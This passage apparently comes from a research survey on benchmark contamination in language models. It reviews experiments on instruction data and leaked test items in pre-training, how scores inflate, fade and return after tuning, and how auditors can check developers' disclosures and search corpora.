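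### Ability or familiarity with the format

Training on instruction data may raise a model's score because the model has become more capable, or because it has learned to answer in the form the test requires. Some developers openly add the data for the second reason. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which studied whether filtering pre-training data can keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model, added instruction-like data late in training to make the models familiar with the evaluation task. This is sensible, since researchers can learn little about what a model knows from a low score if it can't handle multiple-choice questions.

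If the gain comes mostly from learning the test format, a small amount of instruction data should produce most of it, and it should extend to any test with the same format. It should also disappear once the model trained without instruction data is briefly trained on that format. A gain in ability should grow with more data and remain after both models have learned the format.

The clearest evidence for the format explanation is the C3 column in the table for LLaMA-2-7B. LLaMA-2 had seen very little Chinese, yet training on MMLU's English practice questions raised its score on C3's Chinese reading questions from 37.7 to 78.1. Adding the other training splits, including C3's own, made almost no difference. The model can't have learned Chinese from English questions, so it must already have been able to read the passages fairly well, and the practice taught it to pick an option.

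Including the test prompts in training can also raise scores. Zhou and colleagues trained models on the same questions with and without the wording and worked examples used in the tests. Including these raised LLaMA-2-7B's GSM8K score from 23.9 to 30.2 and OpenLLaMA-3B's from 9.1 to 17.8, but made little difference on most of the reading and commonsense tests.

Palavalli and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed the stories from the spare Children's Book Test examples, leaving only the questions and answers. GPT-2's score still rose from 19.4% to 40.8% without extra training on stories. The same change added only three points on SQuAD, so format evidently matters more for some tests than others.

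In *Advancing Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the best attempt to separate the two explanations. They continued the pre-training of Llama 2 on general and mathematical text, with or without 7.2 billion tokens of math problems and solutions. Unlike most of the other teams, they describe removing documents that overlapped with their tests. They also used two recent sets of Chinese exam questions, ZHONGKAO (for entry to high school) and GAOKAO (for entry to university), which didn't exist when Llama 2 came out. The average score on GSM8K, MATH and these two sets was 19.1% for the model trained without the problems and solutions and 39.5% for the model trained with them.

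They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on just 1% of the problems, enough to teach them how to respond but probably not much mathematics. Both improved by a similar amount, mainly because their output became less inconsistent and repetitive. The model originally trained without the problems remained well behind, which suggests that format was not the whole explanation.

The team also fine-tuned the weaker model on larger shares of the problems. Its score jumped with the first 1% and then rose slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. The jump seems to come from learning the format, and the slow rise from practice with mathematics. After subtracting the effect of the initial 1%, fine-tuning on all 7.2 billion tokens produced only about 60% of the gain that the same problems produced in pre-training.

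### Gains that outlast tuning

Few people use base models directly, so it matters whether the advantage lasts through post-training. If it didn't, instruction data in pre-training would mainly distort comparisons between base models.

*MiniCPM* (2024), the report on a family of small Chinese and English models, describes an early test. The developers trained a 2.4-billion-parameter model with two versions of the decay phase, one with instruction data and one without, then gave both resulting models the same fine-tuning on four billion tokens. The model with instruction data in its decay phase scored higher on MMLU (50.9 against 44.6), C-Eval (52.6 against 40.0) and GSM8K (42.3 against 27.7).

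The developers also checked whether more fine-tuning could replace the early exposure. For a 1.2-billion-parameter model, doubling the fine-tuning data from six to twelve billion tokens made almost no difference. Adding instruction data to the decay phase raised its C-Eval score by 8 points, but its GSM8K score fell from 34.2 to 31.8. For both models, the decay phase with instruction data also included high-quality text without questions and answers, so the gains can't be attributed to instruction data alone.

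Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested this on a much larger scale. They pre-trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on general text, including mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the text was questions with worked answers, drawn from a large and varied NVIDIA collection, a smaller set of long, carefully selected solutions, or both. The team then fine-tuned all four on the same solutions and trained two of them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. The table compares the two that had this further training. One was pre-trained only on general text and the other with both collections.

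| Stage | GSM8K, without / with | MATH-500, without / with | MMLU, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 59.7 / 85.1 | 34.6 / 59.6 | 61.7 / 65.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 81.2 / 92.8 | 69.9 / 90.9 | 52.1 / 73.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 83.8 / 93.1 | 72.1 / 87.1 | 41.1 / 72.9 |

Akter and colleagues conclude that early reasoning data gives a model a lasting advantage that grows at each stage. Their claim that the advantage lasts seems right. Even with twice as much fine-tuning data, the model without early reasoning data averaged 34.0 across the team's groups of tests, while the weakest model with early reasoning data averaged 37.3. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the final scores were 12.3% without early reasoning data and 45.2% with it.

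The evidence that the advantage grows is weaker. The gap shrank from 25 points to 9 on GSM8K and from 25 to 15 on MATH-500. It grew on MMLU, but largely because the model without reasoning data dropped from 61.7 to 41.1. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have erased that much knowledge. The team used different software and different tests for the base and tuned models, and the tuned model may often have failed to give an answer that the software could read. Its score of 15.9% on a hard subset of GPQA supports this suspicion, because each question has four options and random guessing would give 25%. The growing gap may therefore partly reflect a format problem that reappeared after tuning. The paper also describes no search for test items in the reasoning data, so the lasting advantage could include some recall.

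Sometimes the benefit appears only after reinforcement learning. *OctoThinker* (2025), a study of how late pre-training affects reinforcement learning, added 1% instruction data to a mix of web text and worked solutions. The models trained with this addition began to outperform those trained without it after 150 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning. An auditor who tested only the base models could miss such an effect.

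Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that gains from pre-training on benchmark-like text may limit how much post-training improves a model. *DAiSy* (2026), which introduces a method for selecting useful pre-training text, tested this by tuning 720-million-parameter models on instruction data for up to five passes. With prompts in the chat format, the models pre-trained on selected text stayed 2.0 to 4.8 points ahead of the baseline after every pass. This evidence is indirect because the method selects text of any kind, but it is consistent with the other results.

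A gain that remains after equal tuning must involve more than format. It could still be narrow, because a model trained on a million algebra problems will probably still score higher on algebra without being any better at other things.

### Tasks unlike the added data

Scores on tasks unlike the instruction data can also help distinguish the two explanations. These scores should rise if the data makes the model more capable in general, but stay the same if the model has only learned a format, or fall if what it learned interferes with those tasks.

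Other abilities declined when researchers trained models on task data with little or no ordinary text mixed in. After training on the billion tokens of exercises, Skywork's loss rose from 1.86 to 2.09 on English web text and from 2.08 to 2.21 on Chinese web text. The English increase means that the model gave the correct next token about a fifth less probability on average. Zhou and colleagues tested their models on three tasks that weren't in the added data. LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 68.2% to 61.0%, and the share of programming problems it solved within ten attempts fell from 26.8% to 8.5%. Its score for summarizing news articles fell from 8.67 to 0.25, which means that its summaries shared almost no wording with the reference summaries.

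Some of this damage was superficial. Zhou and colleagues tuned two versions of LLaMA-2-7B on general instructions, one with the earlier benchmark training and one without. The two were then almost equal at summarizing. The benchmark training had probably just taught the model to give very short answers. The version with that training still scored lower on programming, at 20.7% against 28.7%, and on predicting the last word.

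Mixing in enough ordinary text seems to prevent the worst of this. The Skywork team report that the loss on web text stayed stable during their full second stage, which was mostly ordinary text. Akter and colleagues also used mostly general text, and found that adding reasoning data raised GSM8K by 25 points but barely changed the scores on two commonsense tests (HellaSwag went from 77.4 to 76.7 and WinoGrande from 70.6 to 69.4).

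Gains can be narrow even within one subject. Chen and colleagues added only middle-school problems to the pre-training mix in one run and only high-school problems in another, then compared each model with one trained on neither.

| Problems added | ZHONGKAO (high-school entry) | GAOKAO (university entry) | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle school | +24.0 | 0.0 | +5.6 | +1.2 |
| High school | +3.5 | +14.9 | +4.3 | −4.2 |

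The models seem to have gotten better at the kinds of problem they had practiced. If they had only learned how to lay out a solution, or had become better at mathematics in general, they should have improved by similar amounts on all four tests, since all four consist of math problems.

Training on one type of problem sometimes raised scores on another. When Chen and colleagues added only problems with long solutions, the score on easy problems rose from 14.9% to 35.8%, whereas adding only easy problems raised it to 27.6%. The problems with long solutions contained nearly twice as many tokens, which may account for some of the difference, but the model clearly learned something from them that it could use on easy problems. None of these experiments found a comparable gain on tasks outside the subjects and question types that the researchers had added.

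## What happens when test items and their labels are seen in pre-training

The experiments in the previous section added questions that resembled the tests. Other researchers have put the test items themselves into the training text, with and without their labels, and measured how much scores rose. Several then kept training their models, because a model may train on trillions of other tokens after seeing a test item, and most people use it only after further tuning.

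### Memorizing a label and exploiting it

A model can retain the answer to a test question without using it on the test. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, designed an experiment to tell the two apart. They split a test set at random and added one half, labels included, to the pre-training text, along with the benchmark's labeled training split. The other half stayed out. After pre-training, they fine-tuned the model on the same training split. Both halves come from the same distribution, so any gap between the scores on them, apart from chance, must come from pre-training. They measured this gap twice:

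mem = accuracy on seen items − accuracy on unseen items, before fine-tuning

expl = accuracy on seen items − accuracy on unseen items, after fine-tuning

Memorization (mem) depends on how often the pre-trained model can fill in an item's blanked-out label. Exploitation (expl) depends on how well the fine-tuned model does the task in the ordinary way.

The model was BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. The main dataset was SST-5, a set of movie-review sentences labeled on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. When the pre-training text consisted of 60 million tokens of Wikipedia and 200 copies of the SST-5 data, memorization reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40.

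Memorization and exploitation don't always move together. With 100 copies and 600 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorization was 15 points but exploitation was less than 1. When the SST-5 data appeared only in the first third of pre-training, exploitation reached 17 points and exceeded memorization, so fine-tuning had brought out something the fill-in test missed. When the data appeared at the end, memorization stayed fairly high but exploitation vanished. The falling learning rate partly explains this, since both measures rose for late data when Magar and Schwartz kept the rate constant. An auditor who probes only the base model could therefore raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

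Exploitation also varied with the random seed used in fine-tuning. Two of the three seeds that produced the most exploitation were also among the three with the lowest accuracy on unseen items. This suggests some tradeoff between using stored labels and learning the task.

These models were tiny by current standards, and the numbers of copies don't apply to newer models. BERT blanks out each token with a probability of 15%, so 100 copies trained it to predict each label only about 15 times. A model that predicts the next token would have trained on each label all 100 times.

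Exploitation, like any comparison of seen with unseen items, leaves out gains that spread to the unseen items. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on exact copies of half the ZebraLogic puzzles, its score rose by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 on the other, so exploitation would be only 5 points.

### Questions with and without their answers

Test questions often appear on the web without their answers, and a model might benefit from the questions alone. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, measured this by pre-training the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They trained one version with no added test data, one with the input text of every test item added, and one with the input text followed by the test prompt and the correct answer. The table gives each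 version's average over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Benchmark and measure | No test data | Inputs only | Inputs, prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (positive or negative review), accuracy | 48.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 22.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the right answer (F1) | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 16.4 | 17.9 | 19.5 |
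| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, overall quality score | 0.597 | 0.617 | 0.700 |

The first two rows reveal little because all three models scored close to chance, which is 50% on SST-2 and 25% on MMLU, so none of them could do either task. Jiang and colleagues suggest that answers added nothing on SST-2 because classifying a review mostly requires understanding its text, but the lack of improvement needs no explanation when scores are this close to chance. The results for SQuAD and summary quality are more informative. Inputs alone helped a little on both, and most of the gain came from adding the prompts and answers.

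Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, ran a much larger experiment of this kind on machine translation, where an item consists of a source sentence and its translation, the target. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They had first searched this text for their test sentences and dropped the roughly 10% they found from the tests. For each condition, they returned to a saved checkpoint and continued training with test items mixed in. The items came from the 2023 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition, and the 2024 edition served as a clean comparison. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

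| Test data in training | 1-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentences only | no consistent gain | no consistent gain |
| Target sentences only | no consistent gain | no consistent gain |
| Source and target together, in the test's format | up to about 9 points | up to about 30 points |

When pre-training included only the sources or only the targets, any improvement on the 2023 test was about the same as on the 2024 test, so the exposure did not inflate the score. When it included source-target pairs, the improvement on the 2023 test was up to 26 points larger than on the 2024 test. On average, pairs inflated the larger model's score 2.5 times as much as the smaller model's.

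A source and its target can inflate scores even when they appear in different documents. Kocyigit and colleagues inserted the two as separate, unlabeled texts. This inflated scores more than inserting the targets alone, especially for the 8-billion-parameter model, but less than inserting pairs in the test's format. An auditor therefore shouldn't dismiss a benchmark's questions and answer key because they appear on different pages.

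Labels don't help a model that can't understand the items. The same team added translation pairs for Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, three languages they had left out of the pre-training text. Even with 100 copies of the pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model stayed below 2 BLEU points on all three. Among languages the models did know, the gains were larger for translation out of English, where the models started out weaker. Contamination seems to help most on tasks that a model can partly do but hasn't mastered.

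Instruction data often contains test items in the exact form of the test, because some of its templates match the ones that evaluators use, whereas web pages seldom do. A benchmark that leaks through instruction data is therefore likely to leak in this form, which is the most harmful.

### How many copies it takes

Popular benchmarks may appear in a corpus many times. Jiang and colleagues added between one and 20 copies of their test data to the pre-training corpus. On SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD, scores rose until about ten copies and then fell, in some cases below the clean model's score. They call this pattern U-shaped, but the curve is an inverted U. For summaries, the quality score followed the same curve while the word-overlap scores kept rising.

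This pattern probably isn't general. Kocyigit and colleagues saw it for a few language pairs, but for most, and on average, 100 copies of the test pairs inflated scores more than 10 copies did. The decline may come from damage to a small model's general ability. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), who built the *Hubble* models to study memorization, cite earlier experiments in which performance degraded once repeated text exceeded 3% of the corpus. They inserted some test items 256 times but kept all the inserted text below 0.1% of the corpus, and found no such damage.

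The most systematic measurements come from Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues' *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). They pooled seven multiple-choice benchmarks, removed near-duplicate questions, and inserted separate groups of questions 4, 12, 32 or 144 times at random points in training. They held out another 10,000 questions. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. The table shows accuracy in percent.

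| Model size | Not in training | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Accuracy rose with every increase in the number of copies, and four copies raised it by 6 points for the smallest model and more than 15 for the largest. When all the models trained on the same seven billion tokens, the gap between them was wider, with gains of 5 points for the smallest and 20 for the largest. From the four-copy results, Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy might add up to 3 points for the 774-million-parameter model. In preliminary runs with single copies, they mostly saw gains of one or two points, which they couldn't distinguish from chance.

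### Tests that require a written answer

That experiment used only multiple-choice questions, so a model needed only to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. Many current tests require a written solution, which is harder to recall. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, using the 5,000 test problems in MATH. They pre-trained separate models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the problems with their solutions.

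Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test items solved hardly any more problems than uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. For the 344-million-parameter model, 100 copies would be about 2% of the training text, far more than an accidental leak would normally add. Larger models also gained more from the same number of copies.

The models had learned the exact text. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems without changing the numbers, the scores fell to between zero and 0.04%, about what uncontaminated models get. Changing the numbers but not the wording had the same effect. Models this small can hardly do competition mathematics, so they couldn't work out the answers when recall failed. A larger model might well recognize a reworded problem.

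To recall a long solution, a model has to get every token right. Suppose it gives each correct token a probability of 99% and samples its answer from those probabilities. It would reproduce a 15-token solution 86% of the time but a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. In practice, a model that has seen many copies of a solution gives the correct tokens higher probabilities as it goes along. In some of the most contaminated models, these probabilities rose fast enough for the model to recite solutions of almost any length.

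The sampling temperature also affects scores. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token, while at higher temperatures it sometimes picks less probable ones. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test data, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. An evaluator could treat a drop this large as a warning sign of contamination, though so far it has been observed only in small models.

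Even one copy left a trace in the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the clean models' loss on the MATH test in order to estimate how low it could go with unlimited computing power:

L = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation and E is the loss that remains however large C becomes. The paper estimates E at 3.594 for clean training text. Almost all the models that had seen a single copy had a loss below this, so the paper describes one copy as worth more than an infinite amount of clean training.

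The estimate of E looks much too high. A loss of 3.594 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 3% on average, and current models predict mathematical text far better than that. A curve fitted to models this small probably can't be extrapolated that far. The drop in loss is still real, and it shows that a single exposure can change a model's probabilities without changing its score.

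### A model trained on the tests on purpose

In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) at the French research institute Inria tested how much a developer could gain by cheating. They trained a family of French and English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The clean version, called Pepper, had already trained on instruction data and on the training splits of some benchmarks. For another version, Garlic, they mixed benchmark test sets into the last stage of training, adding variants with the answer options shuffled. The table compares five-shot scores for Pepper and Garlic.

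| Benchmark | 1.5 billion | 8 billion | 24 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 38.8 → 39.1 | 54.9 → 59.2 | 55.9 → 70.9 |
| ARC-Challenge in French | 32.9 → 34.6 | 51.1 → 53.0 | 51.5 → 65.7 |
| HellaSwag | 51.8 → 53.5 | 72.7 → 74.5 | 75.6 → 88.3 |
| HellaSwag in French | 47.3 → 49.6 | 65.9 → 69.2 | 65.7 → 86.3 |
| MMLU | – | 52.0 → 64.9 | 52.2 → 79.8 |

The smallest model gained almost nothing, while the largest gained between 13 and 28 points. This fits other evidence that larger models benefit more, although the mixes may have differed between sizes. Even the 24-billion-parameter model scored far below perfect on tests whose answers it had trained on.

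Godey and colleagues expected the test data to have a larger effect. They trained several versions of the 8-billion-parameter model with different shares of test data, and the average score matched that of Qwen2-7B, an ordinary model of similar size, only once the share reached 16% of the last training stage. Further increases helped less and less, even though the model went through the test sets hundreds of times at the higher shares. The researchers suggest that the rest of the training text slowed memorization.

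Other results show that this explanation is incomplete. Bordt's models reached about 96% with 144 copies among billions of tokens of ordinary text, and the Mistral model that Chai and colleagues fine-tuned needed only three copies to reach 97.6% on TruthfulQA. A mismatch between the training and test formats may be part of the reason. Bordt's team inserted exactly the text on which they later scored the models, whereas the Gaperon team reformatted and varied theirs. The Gaperon team also found that when test data made up more than 75% of the mix, scores became extremely sensitive to prompt phrasing, and even a small mismatch made them collapse. The low learning rate at the end of training may also have contributed.

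The Garlic models did not get worse at benchmarks that the team had left out of the training data. On CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 39.4% to 56.3% when test data made up 16% of the training mix. Scores on the other three left-out benchmarks changed by a few points at most. CareQA is multiple choice, like MMLU, so practice with that kind of question probably explains much of the gain. An evaluator who tests a suspect model on an unseen benchmark in the same format could therefore see a high score and wrongly conclude that the model isn't contaminated.

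The quality of the model's writing fell more. A Llama model rated continuations of short stories on a five-point scale. As the share of test data rose to 50%, the ratings for coherence, style and originality each dropped by about half a point, but the grammar rating hardly changed.

### How the effect fades

Test items that a model sees early in training may have little influence by the end. Bordt and colleagues inserted test questions during one early stretch of a small model's training, then continued on fresh text. The model's advantage on those questions shrank steadily and disappeared after about five times the amount of training text that the Chinchilla ratio recommends, even for questions it had seen 144 times. Some of the advantage remained when the team kept repeating the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text.

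They found similar forgetting in OLMo-7B, an early open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training on four copies each of HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy and PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning) raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, it had lost 87% of that gain. About 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA, and no significant effect was left on WinoGrande or ARC-Easy. The 1-billion-parameter version forgot at the same rate relative to its size, so a model with six times the parameters needed about six times the text to forget as much.

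One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step. An update made at step s has shrunk by step t to this fraction of its original size:

w = (1 − γ₍s+1₎λ) × (1 − γ₍s+2₎λ) × … × (1 − γ₍t₎λ)

γ is the learning rate at each step and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a λ of 0.1, about 5% of an update is left after 100,000 steps. In Bordt's experiments, models forgot test questions faster than this. By the same formula, OLMo-7B would have forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and the largest Llama 3 model would have forgotten the first 10%. These are rough estimates, since early data also influences how a model learns from later data.

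The formula gives much less reassurance about the decay phase. If the learning rate averages 0.00001 over the last 10,000 steps, 99% of an update remains at the end of training. Each update is smaller at that rate, but little new text follows to overwrite it.

In the translation experiments, score inflation depended on when the model saw the test pairs. When Kocyigit and colleagues inserted 100 copies of the pairs early in the 8-billion-parameter model's training, its German-to-English score jumped by about 70 BLEU points, but the gain shrank to about 40 after roughly 100,000 more steps. Inserting the copies later caused a smaller jump but left more inflation at the end of training. Spreading them evenly over training left the most inflation, and Bordt and colleagues also found that spaced repetition was the hardest to forget. Copies of a popular benchmark in web text would normally be spread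 out in this way, because developers shuffle their data.

This seems to conflict with Magar and Schwartz's finding that test data led to more exploitation when it appeared early in training. But their models trained on very little text, so there was less later text to overwrite what they had learned, and the high learning rate at the start would have mattered more.

Adding more clean text also reduces memorization of leaked text. The Hubble models come in versions trained on 100 and 500 billion tokens with the same inserted text, and Wei and colleagues found less memorization with the larger corpus. In versions with text inserted at different stages, the models could forget text that did not appear again later in training. Wei and colleagues advise developers to put sensitive data early in training and to make the rest of the corpus as large as possible. Developers usually do the opposite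 with instruction data, putting it at the end of training.

Contamination can therefore still do harm as training runs grow. Longer training weakens the effect of a fixed number of early copies, but a larger web crawl may bring in more copies, and a larger model retains more from each. Schaeffer and colleagues did find that their larger models lost the advantage of contamination more readily with extra fresh text, but the models they compared all had fewer than 100 million parameters.

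### How tuning can bring it back

Test items leaked into pre-training can affect a model's score after tuning even when they no longer affect the base model's score. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) started from the base versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion). They trained each model for another 25 billion tokens, once on clean text and once on text with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP tests scattered through the first two billion tokens. About a quarter of the text in both runs was math instruction data, so the comparison measures what test items add when a model is already training on plenty of such data.

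Scores on the leaked tests jumped at first, then fell back. By the end, the contaminated and clean base models scored about the same. The researchers then tuned both on the benchmarks' training splits, which contained no test items. They used either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each problem and learns from how their rewards compare. After tuning, the contaminated models scored 2 to 4 points higher in almost every case, and the gap was usually larger after supervised fine-tuning than after GRPO.

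To find out whether this was real improvement, Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the models on GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval. After fine-tuning, the contaminated models' extra advantage appeared only on the leaked tests. After GRPO, a smaller advantage also appeared on the other tests. As model size increased, the gap between the advantage on GSM8K and the advantage on GSMPlus grew with fine-tuning and shrank with GRPO. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded methods the models learned from the leaked solutions, rather than the answers alone.

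The gaps are small for tests of this size. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so if both models score around 50%, the 95% interval for the difference between them is about 4 points either way. That treats the scores as independent, which probably overstates the uncertainty because both models answer the same problems. But each condition had only one training run. The agreement across models and tests is more convincing than any single gap.

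Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also raise a contaminated model's test loss. When they fine-tuned their models on the MATH training split, test loss fell for models pre-trained on fewer than ten copies of the test and rose for those pre-trained on more. The heavily contaminated models got better at new problems but forgot some of the solutions they had memorized, and for models this small the forgetting outweighed the learning. The Qwen and Gemma experiment used five copies, which is in the range where fine-tuning helped, so the two results are compatible. A drop in a benchmark score after fine-tuning might therefore be a sign that the base model had memorized the test.

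### Which leaks matter most

These results can help an auditor judge how much test items found in a corpus matter. Labeled items in the test's own format are the most serious, especially when a large model sees many copies throughout training or near the end. Multiple-choice tests are more vulnerable than tests with long written answers. Benchmark items in decay-phase instruction data meet most of these conditions, even when they are a tiny share of the corpus. A single unlabeled copy on a web page seen early in a long training run probably has no measurable effect.

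The effect of a few labeled copies of test items seen early in training is harder to judge. They may leave no gap in the base model's score but still add a few points after tuning, so an evaluator should repeat the check on the tuned model.

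## Checking the training record and searching the corpus

An audit can begin with whatever the developer has published about the training data. Reading it takes little time and may rule out some tests before anyone runs them. If the corpus is public, an evaluator can also search it for test items, which takes more work and is easier to get wrong.

### GLM-130B's list and its rule

GLM-130B is an English and Chinese model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI. Its developers trained it on 400 billion tokens, 5% of which came from 74 datasets they had rewritten as requests with answers. In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) list all 74 by task and advise users not to test the model's zero-shot or few-shot ability on them.

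The team also adopted a broader rule for the benchmarks they would report themselves:

- If an English task has fixed labels, as natural language inference does, they report no datasets from that task.
- For other English tasks, such as question answering, they report only datasets that clearly come from a different domain than the training datasets.
- They allow all Chinese datasets, because the instruction data included no Chinese tasks.

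The rule is strict about fixed labels because it follows a definition from image recognition, where zero-shot testing means having a model assign labels that it never saw in training. Inference datasets use much the same labels (one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither), so a model trained on one has already seen the labels used in the others. The rule therefore requires a held-out task when the labels are fixed, but allows a held-out dataset from a new domain when they aren't.

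The exemption for Chinese is the weakest part. Zhou and colleagues later found that training on English MMLU questions doubled LLaMA-2-7B's score on a Chinese reading test, so training in one language can evidently raise scores in another. GLM-130B scored at least 260% better than ERNIE Titan 3.0, a Chinese model twice its size, on two Chinese reading-comprehension datasets. Zeng and colleagues suggest that their model's fill-in-the-blank training suited these tests. The instruction data may have helped too, since nine of its 74 datasets involve finding an answer in an English passage.

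The team defend their MMLU score of 44.8% by noting that MMLU came out after the crawl that supplied most of their English text. This is a fair argument against test-set contamination, but it doesn't address task exposure, since the instruction data included 17 datasets listed as multiple-choice question answering.

The team had planned to use the datasets that T0's developers trained on, plus some information-extraction data. By mistake, they left out the extraction data and included the datasets that T0's developers had held out for testing. They corrected this at around step 23,000, roughly halfway through the run. All but one of T0's 11 test datasets are on the list, so anyone who repeated the T0 evaluation on GLM-130B would mostly be testing it on datasets it had trained on. The table of datasets doesn't show which ones the team dropped, but the text of an appendix does, so an auditor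 should read the appendices too.

Instruction data may also affect how much a model gains from solved examples in the prompt. On 24 BIG-bench tasks, three such examples raised GLM-130B's score only from 13.3 to 15.1, while GPT-3's rose from 4.4 to 13.2. Zeng and colleagues think one reason may be that their instruction data contained only requests without solved examples.

### Testing the rule on Galactica

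Galactica, a science model that Meta released in the same year, trained on 106 billion tokens of papers, textbooks and other scientific material. About 0.3% of this was prompts with answers, many of them converted from the training data of existing benchmarks. The model went through the corpus a little more than four times. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) label a benchmark result "in-domain" if the benchmark's training dataset was in the pre-training data, and "out-of-domain" if it wasn't.

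In Galactica's evaluation, "out-of-domain" means only that the dataset was held out, even if the subject is familiar. MedQA-USMLE, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, counts as out-of-domain although Galactica had trained on MedMCQA, another set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. GLM-130B's rule would exclude MedQA-USMLE because it covers the same subject as MedMCQA.

The table shows the medical results. The last column gives the best earlier result from a model fine-tuned for the benchmark. OPT and BLOOM were the largest open models of the time.

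| Benchmark | Label | Galactica | Better of OPT and BLOOM | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | in-domain | 52.9 | 32.5 | 41.0 |
| PubMedQA | in-domain | 77.6 | 73.6 | 72.2 |
| BioASQ | in-domain | 94.3 | 91.4 | 94.8 |
| MedQA-USMLE | out-of-domain | 44.4 | 23.3 | 44.6 |

Galactica's lead over the open models was about 20 points on MedMCQA and 21 on MedQA-USMLE, so training on one dataset and not the other made no visible difference. Similarly, across all 25 question-answering results that Taylor and colleagues report, the lead averages 21 points on the five in-domain tests and 20 points on the rest.

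This pattern would be expected if training on one dataset improves results on similar ones, as GLM-130B's rule assumes. But Galactica was also trained on far more scientific text than OPT or BLOOM, which scored close to chance on many of these tests, and that could produce the same pattern. The comparison with fine-tuned models suggests some benefit from having the benchmark's own training data. Galactica beat the best of them by 12 points on MedMCQA but only matched it on MedQA-USMLE. On BioASQ, however, Galactica gained no advantage despite having the training data.

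Galactica's way of reporting is more useful to an evaluator because it leaves nothing out and lets readers apply a stricter rule, but GLM-130B's rule is a better guide to what a score means. Evaluators could sensibly combine the two by publishing every score, stating whether the item, dataset or task was held out, and treating "out-of-domain" results on closely related datasets as practiced.

### What a developer needs to disclose

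A dataset's name alone leaves important questions open. The table lists what an evaluator needs to know about instruction data and why.

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Name and version of every dataset of questions and answers, under any heading | Developers may file such data under other categories, as happened with Soofi S |
| The split, and how the team checked it | The hosting site had labeled the GPQA test "train" |
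| Number of examples, tokens and repetitions | A dataset can be a tiny share of the tokens and still contain a whole benchmark many times |
| The training steps at which the model saw it | GLM-130B's mix changed partway, and late data tends to leave more of a trace |
| The templates | Scores can rise more when the training and test formats match |
| For synthetic data, the datasets used as seeds | NVIDIA generated questions from the training splits of public benchmarks |
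| The decontamination rule, the benchmarks it covered and the amount it removed | A filter protects only the benchmarks that its developers ran it on |

Taylor and colleagues come close to this standard for their reasoning data. For example, their table shows that they used the training split of GSM8K, with 7,473 prompts and about 3.5 million tokens. However, their summary of all prompts contains an error. It gives a total of 783,599, but the rows add up to about 1.3 million.

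The European Union's AI Act may lead to more disclosure of this kind. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The template covers all stages of training, including instruction data, but developers have to name only the larger public datasets and can describe the rest in general terms. A large collection might therefore be named, but a single benchmark's training split, which may have only a few million tokens, probably would not be. Evaluators can use the summary to find leads, but a dataset's absence from it doesn't prove that the model wasn't trained on that dataset.

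### How to search a readable corpus

When the corpus is public, an evaluator can check for test items directly. A basic search has six steps:

1. Normalize the text. Put the test items and the corpus into the same form, for instance by converting everything to lower case and removing punctuation, formatting marks and extra spaces. Otherwise a stray line break can hide an exact copy.
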